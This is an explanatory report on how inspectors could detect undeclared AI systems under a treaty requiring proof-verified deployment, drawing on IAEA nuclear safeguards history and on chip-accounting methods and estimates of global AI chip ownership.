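# Detecting undeclared AI systems under a treaty that requires verified deployment

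## What is an undeclared AI system, and why can a proof not reveal one?

An undeclared AI system is one that a state trains or runs without reporting it to the inspectors of a treaty it has signed. The term also covers unreported parts of such a system, such as chips, the building that houses them, or a single job running on chips that the inspectors already know about. No treaty requires such reports today, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one might require. They reason that rival states will not limit their own AI unless they can check that others do the same.

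The treaty requires verified deployment, which means that a state may deploy an AI system only if a checked mathematical proof shows that the system meets an agreed safety specification. The state submits the system, the specification and the proof. A computer program called a checker then goes through the proof step by step and accepts or rejects it.

The idea of requiring verified deployment comes from two papers, neither of which drafts a treaty. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that developers should have to prove that a potentially harmful AI meets society's safety standards before deploying it, much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described what such a guarantee would have to contain and suggested that states could use it with each other. A proof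 certificate lets parties who barely trust each other confirm that a system conforms to a specification they can all read. Dalrymple and colleagues compared this to nuclear treaties, which states ratified largely because each could check on the others. But nuclear inspectors also search for sites that a state never declared, and a proof certificate doesn't help find undeclared AI systems.

### What a proof certifies

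Dalrymple and colleagues divide a guarantee into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, and the certificate would show that the risk from an approved sequence stays below a set bound.

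Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof can cover every permitted input. It is also easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Because checking is the easier task, each government in a treaty could write its own checker and would not have to trust anyone else's.

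Even a valid certificate can mislead if the specification or the world model is wrong. A checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, so if the drafters forget a kind of harm, the proof does not rule it out. For errors in the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, this lower bound drops to about 37% over ten thousand steps.

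No frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) appears to have such a proof, partly because there are so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query the model from outside may have to try them all in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, there are $10^{100}$ possible inputs of just twenty tokens. Verifiers that exploit structure in the problem can do better, but *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verification tool for language models, says researchers generally consider sound verification infeasible at this scale.

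Researchers have proved much narrower guarantees. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) covers only the last classification step of the filters that developers place around a model to catch harmful content. Its method gives no certificate for kinds of harm missing from its data, such as help with biological weapons. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers formal bounds on the probability of a harmful output. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a sound bound in place of a full proof, but it would have to cover the system's effects on the world, not only its text.

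This could change quickly. ARIA (2025), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, dropped a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team for its work on AI with verifiable guarantees because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help. AI systems have since become useful at writing formal proofs, but most of that progress is in mathematics and conventional software rather than in proofs about large neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated this limitation. In their plan, AI would discover a method and then rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can handle, so the deployed systems would generally not be neural networks.

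Until somebody makes that work, a verified-deployment rule would keep every current frontier model out of service. A state that secretly used one would have a capability its rivals had given up, so a stricter rule would give states more to gain from cheating.

### A model that the checker never receives

Suppose that engineers overcome all these difficulties and that the checker never makes a mistake. A state submits twelve models, each with a valid proof, and secretly runs a thirteenth. The checker accepts the twelve, and its records are identical to those it would hold if the state had only twelve models. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the records whether the thirteenth exists.

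Let $D$ be the set of systems that the state declares and $R$ the set that it actually runs. The treaty requires every system in $R$ to meet the specification, but the checker establishes this only for the systems in $D$. The checker's result guarantees compliance only if every system in $R$ is also in $D$, and the proofs cannot show this because each one concerns a single system in $D$.

Inspectors call a declaration correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state left nothing out. A proof can help show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about safety tests, noting that an inspectorate could have perfect tests and still not know about hidden models it should be testing. Testing the AI products that a country offers to the public would not be enough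 either, because a government could keep a system to itself and use it for cyber attacks, disinformation or risky research.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to stop the thirteenth model with hardware that physically cannot run code without a proof of compliance. They would oblige every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in this lock. If all capable chips had it, the thirteenth model could not run. But they acknowledge that people can now run openly available models on whatever hardware they can get. A state might also make its own chips without the lock. Somebody would have to establish that no unlocked chips remained in use, which is the same completeness problem applied to chips instead of models.

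Finding undeclared chips is probably easier than finding an undeclared model. A model is a file that takes up almost no physical space, while large numbers of AI chips need a building and a power supply, and somebody has to manufacture them. Baker and colleagues base their approach on chips for a similar reason. Electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to account for all of it, and data and algorithms leave too small a physical trace.

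### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four subgoals. Their report is a working paper from the research organization RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed. It draws on published literature and 18 expert interviews, and the scheme is theoretical and has not yet been tried by any inspectorate. The scheme concerns rules on AI in general, so the last column below shows how it would apply to a treaty based on proofs.

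| What inspectors must establish | How a state could cheat | Does a proof help? |
|---|---|---|
| The state reports its declared uses accurately | It serves an unproved model in place of the proved one | No |
| The declared uses have the required properties | It openly declares a model that breaks the rules and hopes nobody notices | Yes |
| Known data centers have no unreported uses | It runs a secret workload on declared chips | No |
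| No hidden data centers exist | It builds a secret site, or scatters a large number of chips over many places | No |

A proof therefore covers only one of the four subgoals, and a sensible violator looks for the weakest one. By Baker and colleagues' reasoning, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at whichever subgoal inspectors cover worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations under three subgoals and 20% under the fourth, the overall chance of detection is nearer 20%. This rule is approximate, because a state might spread small violations over several subgoals or find the least guarded route too expensive. Replacing a good safety test with a perfect proof would improve only the subgoal that a violator can most easily avoid.

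A proof applies to one exact model, and any further training produces a different one. A state could get a cautious system approved, retrain it in an afternoon, and serve the new version under the old certificate. Whether inspectors can detect this substitution by identifying the model running on a declared chip is a separate technical question.

The obvious hidden site is a secret data center in a remote place, but Baker and colleagues also include the possibility of an undeclared cluster inside a data center that inspectors already know about.

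None of the four subgoals covers a violation by a small system outside any large site. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Covering smaller systems would require more precise methods and more intrusion into small clusters and even consumer hardware. They concede that a frontier model may be dangerous without wide deployment. This gap might be tolerable in a treaty that limited only the training of large models, but a verified-deployment rule covers use, and running a finished model can take far less hardware than training it did.

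### Measuring the size of a hidden project

Discussions of how much a state could hide often use three units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOPs. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a processor built for training and running large AI models. A megawatt (MW), or one million watts, measures the electrical power a site draws.

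10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 MW. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of its server brings the total to about a kilowatt. Cooling and networking require additional power. An H100 can carry out about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the precision common in AI training, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that rate for 100 days would complete about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a project using 10,000 H100-equivalents may need less power than one using actual H100s.

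A treaty would set a compute threshold in one of these units, and its duties would apply only above that threshold. Baker and colleagues use a threshold of thousands of chips but suggest that hundreds of thousands might be more practical, since frontier developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025. By the same rule of thumb, a threshold of 200,000 H100s would leave sites of up to about 200 MW outside the treaty.

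### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are not negotiating a treaty that requires verified deployment. The nearest thing is a dialogue between the United States and China, which Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled the next round of talks for November, according to the Chinese account reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

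On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to evaluate advanced models before release, preserve human control, and report serious incidents directly. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, with their dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر*. Press accounts of the summit leave it unclear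 whether the separate AI talks took place.

None of these announcements mentions declarations, inspections or proofs. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, pointed out that even for an incident channel, each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to the government.

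## How did nuclear inspectors learn to look for undeclared sites?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that states are not using them to make weapons. Until 1991, its inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. They began searching in earnest for what states had left out of their declarations only after Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection.

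### What inspectors checked before 1991

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons. It forbids its other members from acquiring them and requires those members to accept IAEA checks called safeguards. Each of these states lists the facilities that hold nuclear material, such as uranium and plutonium, and keeps accounts of the material at each one. Inspectors visit to count and measure the material. They leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit.

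This works well for material at declared sites. The IAEA designs its checks to have a 90–95% chance of catching a state that diverts the most sensitive material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The IAEA has no comparable figure for a secret plant that uses material its inspectors never knew about.

Experts suggest several reasons why negotiators left this gap, though Baker warns that these experts cite little evidence. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They thought few states could master every stage of nuclear production alone, and that no government would let inspectors roam its territory. The IAEA also had no good method for finding a hidden plant. Most of these beliefs were reasonable at the time but became outdated. The belief about intelligence agencies proved wrong in Iraq.

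### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research center, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in adjacent buildings that the inspectors did not visit, and at other sites that Iraq had never declared.

The program came to light only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, after which the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access than the NPT had. That June, as Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, machines that use large magnets to enrich uranium (raise the proportion of the isotope that weapons need). Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, later compared Iraq's effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on nuclear safety.

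Iraq's declaration had been largely correct but badly incomplete. North Korea's was incorrect, which led inspectors to suspect that it was also incomplete.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped cloths over surfaces in the plant and sent the dust to laboratories. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium. Analysts can therefore use the americium in a sample to estimate when the plutonium was separated. They found signs of several rounds of separation, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

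Separating plutonium also produces radioactive waste, and the IAEA suspected that North Korea was hiding some at two undeclared sites. US satellite photographs supported the suspicion. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, a rarely used right to visit places outside a state's declaration. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it was leaving the NPT. Although inspectors had caught the false declaration within a year, North Korea went on to test its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

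South Africa was an easier case for the IAEA in the same period. Its government had dismantled its nuclear weapons and wanted to prove it. Because it cooperated, inspectors learned what they would need to check that a declaration was complete.

The IAEA's governing board responded from 1992 by affirming that inspectors must check whether states' declarations are complete as well as correct. IAEA staff divided the new measures into those that existing agreements already allowed and those that needed new legal authority, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). Environmental sampling at declared sites was already allowed, and by mid-1997 inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants and 39 hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. Part of the gap before 1991 therefore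 existed because the IAEA had not used powers it already held.

The other measures took longer. Representatives of 61 states negotiated them over four sessions, and the board approved the resulting text on May 15, 1997, six years after inspectors entered the hidden sites in Iraq.

### What the Additional Protocol requires

This text is the Model Additional Protocol, IAEA document INFCIRC/540. It is a template for an agreement between the IAEA and a single state, and a state can belong to the NPT without accepting it. Slovenia's version follows the model closely. It appears in *Zakon o ratifikaciji Dodatnega protokola k Sporazumu* (2000), published in Uradni list RS, the country's official gazette.

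Its biggest change is to what a state must report. Under the older agreements, states mainly reported nuclear material. Slovenia must also report government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It must make every reasonable effort to report private research on the most sensitive steps, such as enrichment. It must also describe each building on every nuclear site and supply a map, so a state that repeated what Iraq did at Tuwaitha would now have to file a false report. Slovenia also reports on its uranium mines and its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

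The protocol also covers equipment. One annex lists products whose manufacture a state must report, including centrifuge tubes and the kind of electromagnetic separator that Iraq had used. Another lists equipment whose export a state must report every quarter, with the quantity and intended destination. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the shipment. If the two accounts differ, inspectors have a lead to investigate.

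Inspectors also gain new rights of entry, which the protocol calls complementary access. They must normally give 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site and want to see another building there, they need give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They must give their reasons in writing, and they usually have to let the state explain a discrepancy before they ask to visit. They are not allowed to check the whole declaration "mechanistically or systematically."

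These rights vary by location. A state must admit inspectors to any part of a declared nuclear site. If it cannot admit them to a centrifuge workshop or research laboratory elsewhere, it must try to satisfy them by other means. The IAEA may also select any other location in the country, but at first inspectors may only take environmental samples there. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question. If the state cannot provide access to such a location, it must try to offer samples from an adjacent one.

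Environmental samples can be soil, water, vegetation or dust from a wall. Enrichment and plutonium separation release microscopic particles that are very hard to remove completely, and laboratories can tell from their isotopes what kind of work produced them. The protocol also provides for sampling over a wide area, which might reveal a plant that nobody had located. Until the IAEA's board approves this method, inspectors cannot use it, and somebody has to tell them where to take samples.

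### How the IAEA evaluates a whole state

The IAEA used to judge each facility separately. It now also assesses the state as a whole, comparing its declaration with inspection results, satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and news reports. If one country reported exporting specialized pumps to another whose declaration mentioned no plant that would need them, analysts could search satellite images for new construction and ask the importing state for an explanation. If the images showed a new building and the explanation did not satisfy the analysts, inspectors could visit the building and take samples.

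Inspectors first narrow the search with a method that takes little effort per site, then use a more demanding one to confirm or dismiss each lead. Baker compares this to pooled testing for a disease. If analysts screened 10,000 buildings with a method that wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would get about 100 false leads. Inspectors could handle that many if a day's visit and a few cloth wipes were enough to settle each one.

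Screening has improved since the 1990s. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe daily commercial satellite images, infrared sensors that can detect heat from reactors or enrichment plants, and software that searches shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. They add that automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise the signs.

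Each year the IAEA reports its conclusions about each state. If a state has both the older agreement and the protocol, and analysts find no sign of diverted material or of undeclared material and activities, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. Inspectors call this the broader conclusion. The IAEA infers it from a thorough search that found nothing, so its reliability depends on how likely the search was to detect a violation if there was one. Unlike a proof checker, the IAEA has to judge whether it has searched enough to draw its conclusion.

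The IAEA can take years to evaluate a state for undeclared activities. In 2021, 132 states had both agreements in force, and the IAEA had not finished evaluating 60 of them. The figure before the pandemic was 62 out of 131, so the pandemic did not cause the delay. The IAEA does not draw the broader conclusion for states with only the older agreement.

### Who found the later sites

Three later cases show where the first information about a hidden plant tends to come from.

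| Site | Who found it | By what means | How far along it was | Additional Protocol in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran: enrichment plant, made public in August 2002 | An Iranian exile group named it publicly; US intelligence reportedly knew of it already | The exiles cited sources inside Iran | A pilot plant was close to starting up, and the main underground halls were under construction | No. Iran signed in December 2003 |
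| Dair Alzour, Syria: reactor, bombed by Israel in September 2007 | Israeli and US intelligence | Satellite images and photographs from inside the building | Nearly complete, but not yet operating | No |
| Fordow, Iran: enrichment plant inside a mountain, made public in September 2009 | US, British and French intelligence; Iran informed the IAEA days before they announced it | Several years of intelligence work, most of it still secret | Under construction, with no centrifuges installed | No. Iran had stopped applying it in 2006 |

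IAEA inspectors did not find any of the three sites, but they later established what the sites were and which other activities Iran and Syria had concealed. In 2003 they took samples at an Iranian workshop linked to Natanz and found particles of enriched uranium, although Iran had renovated the building before letting them in. Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building by the time inspectors arrived in 2008, but they still found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor.

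Baker finds the same division of labor in the wider history of inspections. The IAEA analyzes its own data for signs of hidden plants but has no comprehensive way of finding them, and tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable. Those agencies also need the IAEA, because other governments have reason to doubt an accusation from a rival's spies and are more likely to accept one based on samples taken by international inspectors.

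By Baker's count, seven states have pursued nuclear weapons while members of the NPT. None acquired one before leaving the treaty. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors under the older agreements missed. Baker also says no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility covered by those agreements. Iraq is at least close to an exception, because after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it prepared to extract weapons-grade uranium from its declared reactor fuel. The bombing that began the following January cut the effort short.

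The record is better where the Additional Protocol was in force, but it is very limited. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while under the protocol. This could mean that the protocol deters cheating, or that states planning to cheat do not sign it. The three sites in the table fit either explanation.

The only partial test comes from Iran, which applied the protocol again from 2016 until February 2021. In that period, inspectors took samples at three undeclared locations, at least some of which other states had told them about, and found uranium particles at all three. The IAEA has since judged that the locations belonged to a program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The case is therefore good evidence that sampling can expose work more than fifteen years after it ended, but it provides very little evidence of how quickly the protocol would reveal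 a project in progress.

### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors have lost most of their remaining access to Iran. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and the visit never took place. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

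Inspectors also cannot say what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a weapon. Another war began in February 2026 and damaged more facilities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that September but have had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month. Without access, the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted the uranium, though the lack of access does not show that it has.

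The dispute was still unresolved at the end of November. At an IAEA board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections of facilities under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks on them. He also said that Iran had built sites underground because it feared attack by the United States and Israel (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

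### What carries over to AI

The wider declaration is the nuclear measure that carries over best to an AI treaty. States must report centrifuge factories, which hold no uranium, because a secret enrichment plant has to get its centrifuges from somewhere. An AI treaty could similarly require reports on factories that make AI chips and the memory they use, on companies that assemble servers, and on plans for new data centers. Inspectors could then compare many more statements with each other and with satellite images, so a state hiding one data center would have to keep several reports consistent with the lie.

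A wider declaration also makes omissions suspicious. If inspectors discover a nuclear facility that a state was obliged to report but didn't, they have reason to suspect a violation, since states seldom have a peaceful reason to hide one. This inference would be weaker for AI, because companies use the same chips for advertising, drug research and weather forecasting, and often keep new data centers quiet for commercial reasons. An unreported site with a few hundred chips might be an oversight, but one with 100,000 would be much harder to explain innocently. A high compute threshold for reporting would therefore make omissions more suspicious, but it would leave smaller sites outside the treaty.

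Supply reporting should also work for AI chips. Exporters could report each shipment and importing states could confirm it, as they do with nuclear equipment. But export reports like the protocol's would not cover chips that a state made for itself. Under the protocol, states report only the scale of their equipment manufacturing, not where each item went. An AI treaty would need fuller production reports from states that make their own chips.

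Environmental sampling has no clear counterpart for AI. A data center draws power and gives off heat only while it runs, and it leaves nothing in the dust or soil to show what it computed. Logs and model files may survive on its disks, but the operator can erase them or take the disks away. Inspectors who arrive in time can still find the chips, which would settle whether the site was undeclared, but the chips alone would not show whether anyone had used them to run an unproved model. If the operator had already moved the chips out, inspectors might find an empty hall with a large electricity supply and no way to tell what had been in it.

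The Additional Protocol lets inspectors go almost anywhere because their first step is only to take samples, which reveals little about a site's other secrets. An AI treaty that copied this clause would give inspectors a right they could not use, because they would need to enter and look at the equipment from the start. Nuclear negotiators allowed that at such locations only as a fallback. Under an AI treaty, each false lead would also be harder to resolve, so inspectors could follow up fewer of them.

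The method of evaluating a whole state carries over to AI, but the resulting broader conclusion would probably deserve less confidence. The nuclear conclusion rests partly on sampling, and an evaluation that stays open for years would be little use against a training run that takes a few months. There is also less reason to think that successful cheating would eventually become known. Baker argues that few nuclear arsenals can have remained secret, because a weapon deters other states only if they know about it. But an AI system used for cyber attacks or research could be more valuable to a state if nobody else knew it existed.

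An AI treaty would also rely on intelligence agencies, whether or not its drafters wanted it to. If the treaty were between the United States and China, the best information about each side's hidden sites would often come from the other side. Inspectors would need an independent way to confirm that information, but they would have no equivalent of the cloth wipes that nuclear inspectors use to collect traces of nuclear material.

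A treaty between these two countries would also differ from the agreements that produced most of this experience. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's inspection of civilian programs from the arms control treaties that rival powers use to check each other's weapons, and criticizes AI researchers for often confusing the two. The Additional Protocol was designed mainly for states that had given up nuclear weapons. According to Baker, under the American treaties with Moscow that allowed inspections, inspectors visited only declared facilities and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other remote methods. Neither Washington nor Moscow has ever given the other's inspectors the right to take samples almost anywhere in its territory.

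Baker is still cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large-scale AI training, provided that engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Baker also advises states to start with a limited system and expand it, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. This advice is sensible, but the IAEA's powers grew mainly because it had missed Iraq's secret weapons program. Allison and Herzog find that advances in detecting nuclear programs have generally followed crises. States that wait for a comparable failure in AI before strengthening verification risk one they can't recover from.

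Baker reasoned in 2023 that states would probably agree to disclose where their data centers are, because nearly all of them had disclosed their nuclear facilities. This reason for optimism is weaker now that Israel and the United States have bombed several of the facilities that Iran had declared. A government deciding whether to give inspectors a list of its largest data centers would have to consider that an enemy might use the list to choose targets.

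## Can counting chips show that some are missing?

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's records by drawing up a material balance. They take the amount of material it held at the last inspection, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure on site. Chip accounting applies the same arithmetic to AI chips. For one country over one year, the number of missing chips is

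$$M = S + P + I - E - R - C$$

where $S$ is the stock at the start of the year, $P$ is production, $I$ and $E$ are imports and exports, $R$ is the number of chips that inspectors have confirmed as retired, and $C$ is the number they count at the end. Suppose a state starts with 500,000 chips, makes 200,000, imports 300,000, exports 100,000 and scraps 50,000. Inspectors should then find 850,000. If they find only 840,000, the state has 10,000 chips to explain.

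Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. Uranium moves through a plant as powder, pellets and scrap, so every measurement has some error, and that error can conceal a small theft. Each chip is a single object with a serial number that inspectors can check against a register, so a surplus at one site cannot cancel out a shortage at another.

They can also check a random sample. Baker gives a formula for its size. If $M$ of the $N$ chips on a register are absent, the number of chips inspectors must ask to see, to have a probability $p$ of finding at least one absent, is about

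$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-M/N)}$$

If 200,000 of the 20 million chips on a register are missing, inspectors who check about 230 at random have a 90% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. If 10,000 are missing, they need to check about 4,600 for the same chance. An operator might claim that the selected chips had just left for another site, so Baker suggests requiring data centers to keep each chip for a minimum period before moving it.

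But inspectors draw this sample from the register, so it can't include unregistered chips. It can test whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. The balance can also miss unregistered chips. If a state leaves 100,000 chips out of its opening stock and keeps them hidden, then $S$ and $C$ are both 100,000 too low, and $M$ is still zero. Chip accounting can reveal unregistered chips only if inspectors have figures for stock and production that don't come from the state.

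### Following new chips

Inspectors could get such figures for new chips from the companies that make them. A factory called a fab prints the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly enough for AI work. Other companies test the chip, build it into a server and ship it to a data center.

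Very few companies can do the hardest steps in making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips.

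Inspectors could begin counting chips at a few sites and check one company's records against another's. If a packaging plant bought enough memory for 100,000 chips and reported making 80,000, it would have to show inspectors the leftover memory. A central register would then record each chip's owner and location, and every sale or move would update it.

Baker examines how a state could take chips out of such a count. Most of the countermeasures have close parallels in nuclear inspections, but no inspectorate has applied them to AI chips.

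| Stage | How chips could escape the count | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Declared fab | It makes more chips than it reports | Put meters on the machines, compare output with purchases of materials, and monitor the exits |
| Declared fab | It runs chip-making machines that it has not declared | Compare the building with its plans and track sales of the machines |
| Secret fab | Its whole output is unreported | Track sales of machines and materials, and study satellite images |
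| Shipping | Somebody diverts the chips on the way | Film the journey and check serial numbers on arrival |
| Data center | The operator moves chips to a secret site | Install cameras and ask to see randomly chosen chips |
| Disposal | The operator claims to have destroyed chips and keeps them | Watch the destruction |

A secret fab is the least likely of these for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret.

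Falsely reporting chips as retired takes less effort. An operator with a million chips could remove 30,000 a year by reporting 3% of them as broken. Inspectors could insist on watching every retired chip being destroyed. Baker's alternative is to make operators store old chips until they are obsolete. But chips too slow to train a frontier model may still be able to run one.

### The chips that already exist

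Companies sold millions of AI chips before anyone proposed a register, so a treaty would have to begin with an inventory. Each state would declare its data centers, and inspectors would count the chips in them. Scher and Thiergart think this is technically possible today, but difficult because nobody has tracked existing chips centrally.

The best public estimates of who owns the chips come from the research organization Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its estimate of 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million have other owners, some of them unknown.

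Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction of about one million H100-equivalents, or around 5% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 20 million. The number of physical chips could be quite different. For example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts them as two million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore need to record each chip's model as well as its serial number.

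An error of 1% in a count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, enough for two clusters of 100,000. In April 2026, Epoch corrected an error of about a million. It had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly from the category "Other", so chips that didn't exist appeared where a researcher would look for hidden ones.

Most of the untraced chips are probably not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, "Other" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But the limit holds only if all the traced chips are in declared places, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns the chips but not where they are or how they are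 used. A company that owns 500,000 chips could keep 50,000 of them in an undeclared building without changing Epoch's figures.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with chip sellers' revenue, not a direct count of chips, and divides that revenue among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. For example, Epoch raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11% to 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown. Epoch treats chips as sold once they reach the seller's immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and it leaves unsold stock out of its headline figures.

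Inspectors with access to sales ledgers and serial numbers could count chips much more accurately, so the 4.5 million figure is a poor guide to how much a state could hide from them. Concentrated ownership would also help them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and inspectors would spend most of their effort on the other 29%.

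The ownership data that Epoch published in spring 2026 run only to the end of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch used customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. A treaty between these two countries would therefore cover roughly four fifths of that capacity.

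An incomplete first inventory would matter somewhat less over time. Epoch finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months, so chips omitted at the start soon become a small share of the total. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the efficiency of training methods triples each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. A hidden cluster would therefore fall behind the largest declared ones, but it could train better models than when the state hid it.

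### A state that makes its own chips

Comparing trade reports does not help with chips that a state makes for itself. The main example is China, where Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese companies produce and buy.

Epoch assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. Other public data on China are also sparse. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data to compare national computing capacity, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque.

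The concentrated supply chain is less useful for counting chips made in China. TSMC's records don't cover chips from Chinese fabs, which have produced AI chips using older lithography machines than ASML's best. Inspectors would have to go inside those fabs and meter production, or compare production with purchases of materials. They could also check the chip count against the supply of memory, because each AI chip needs a known amount, but only if they can count what Chinese memory makers produce.

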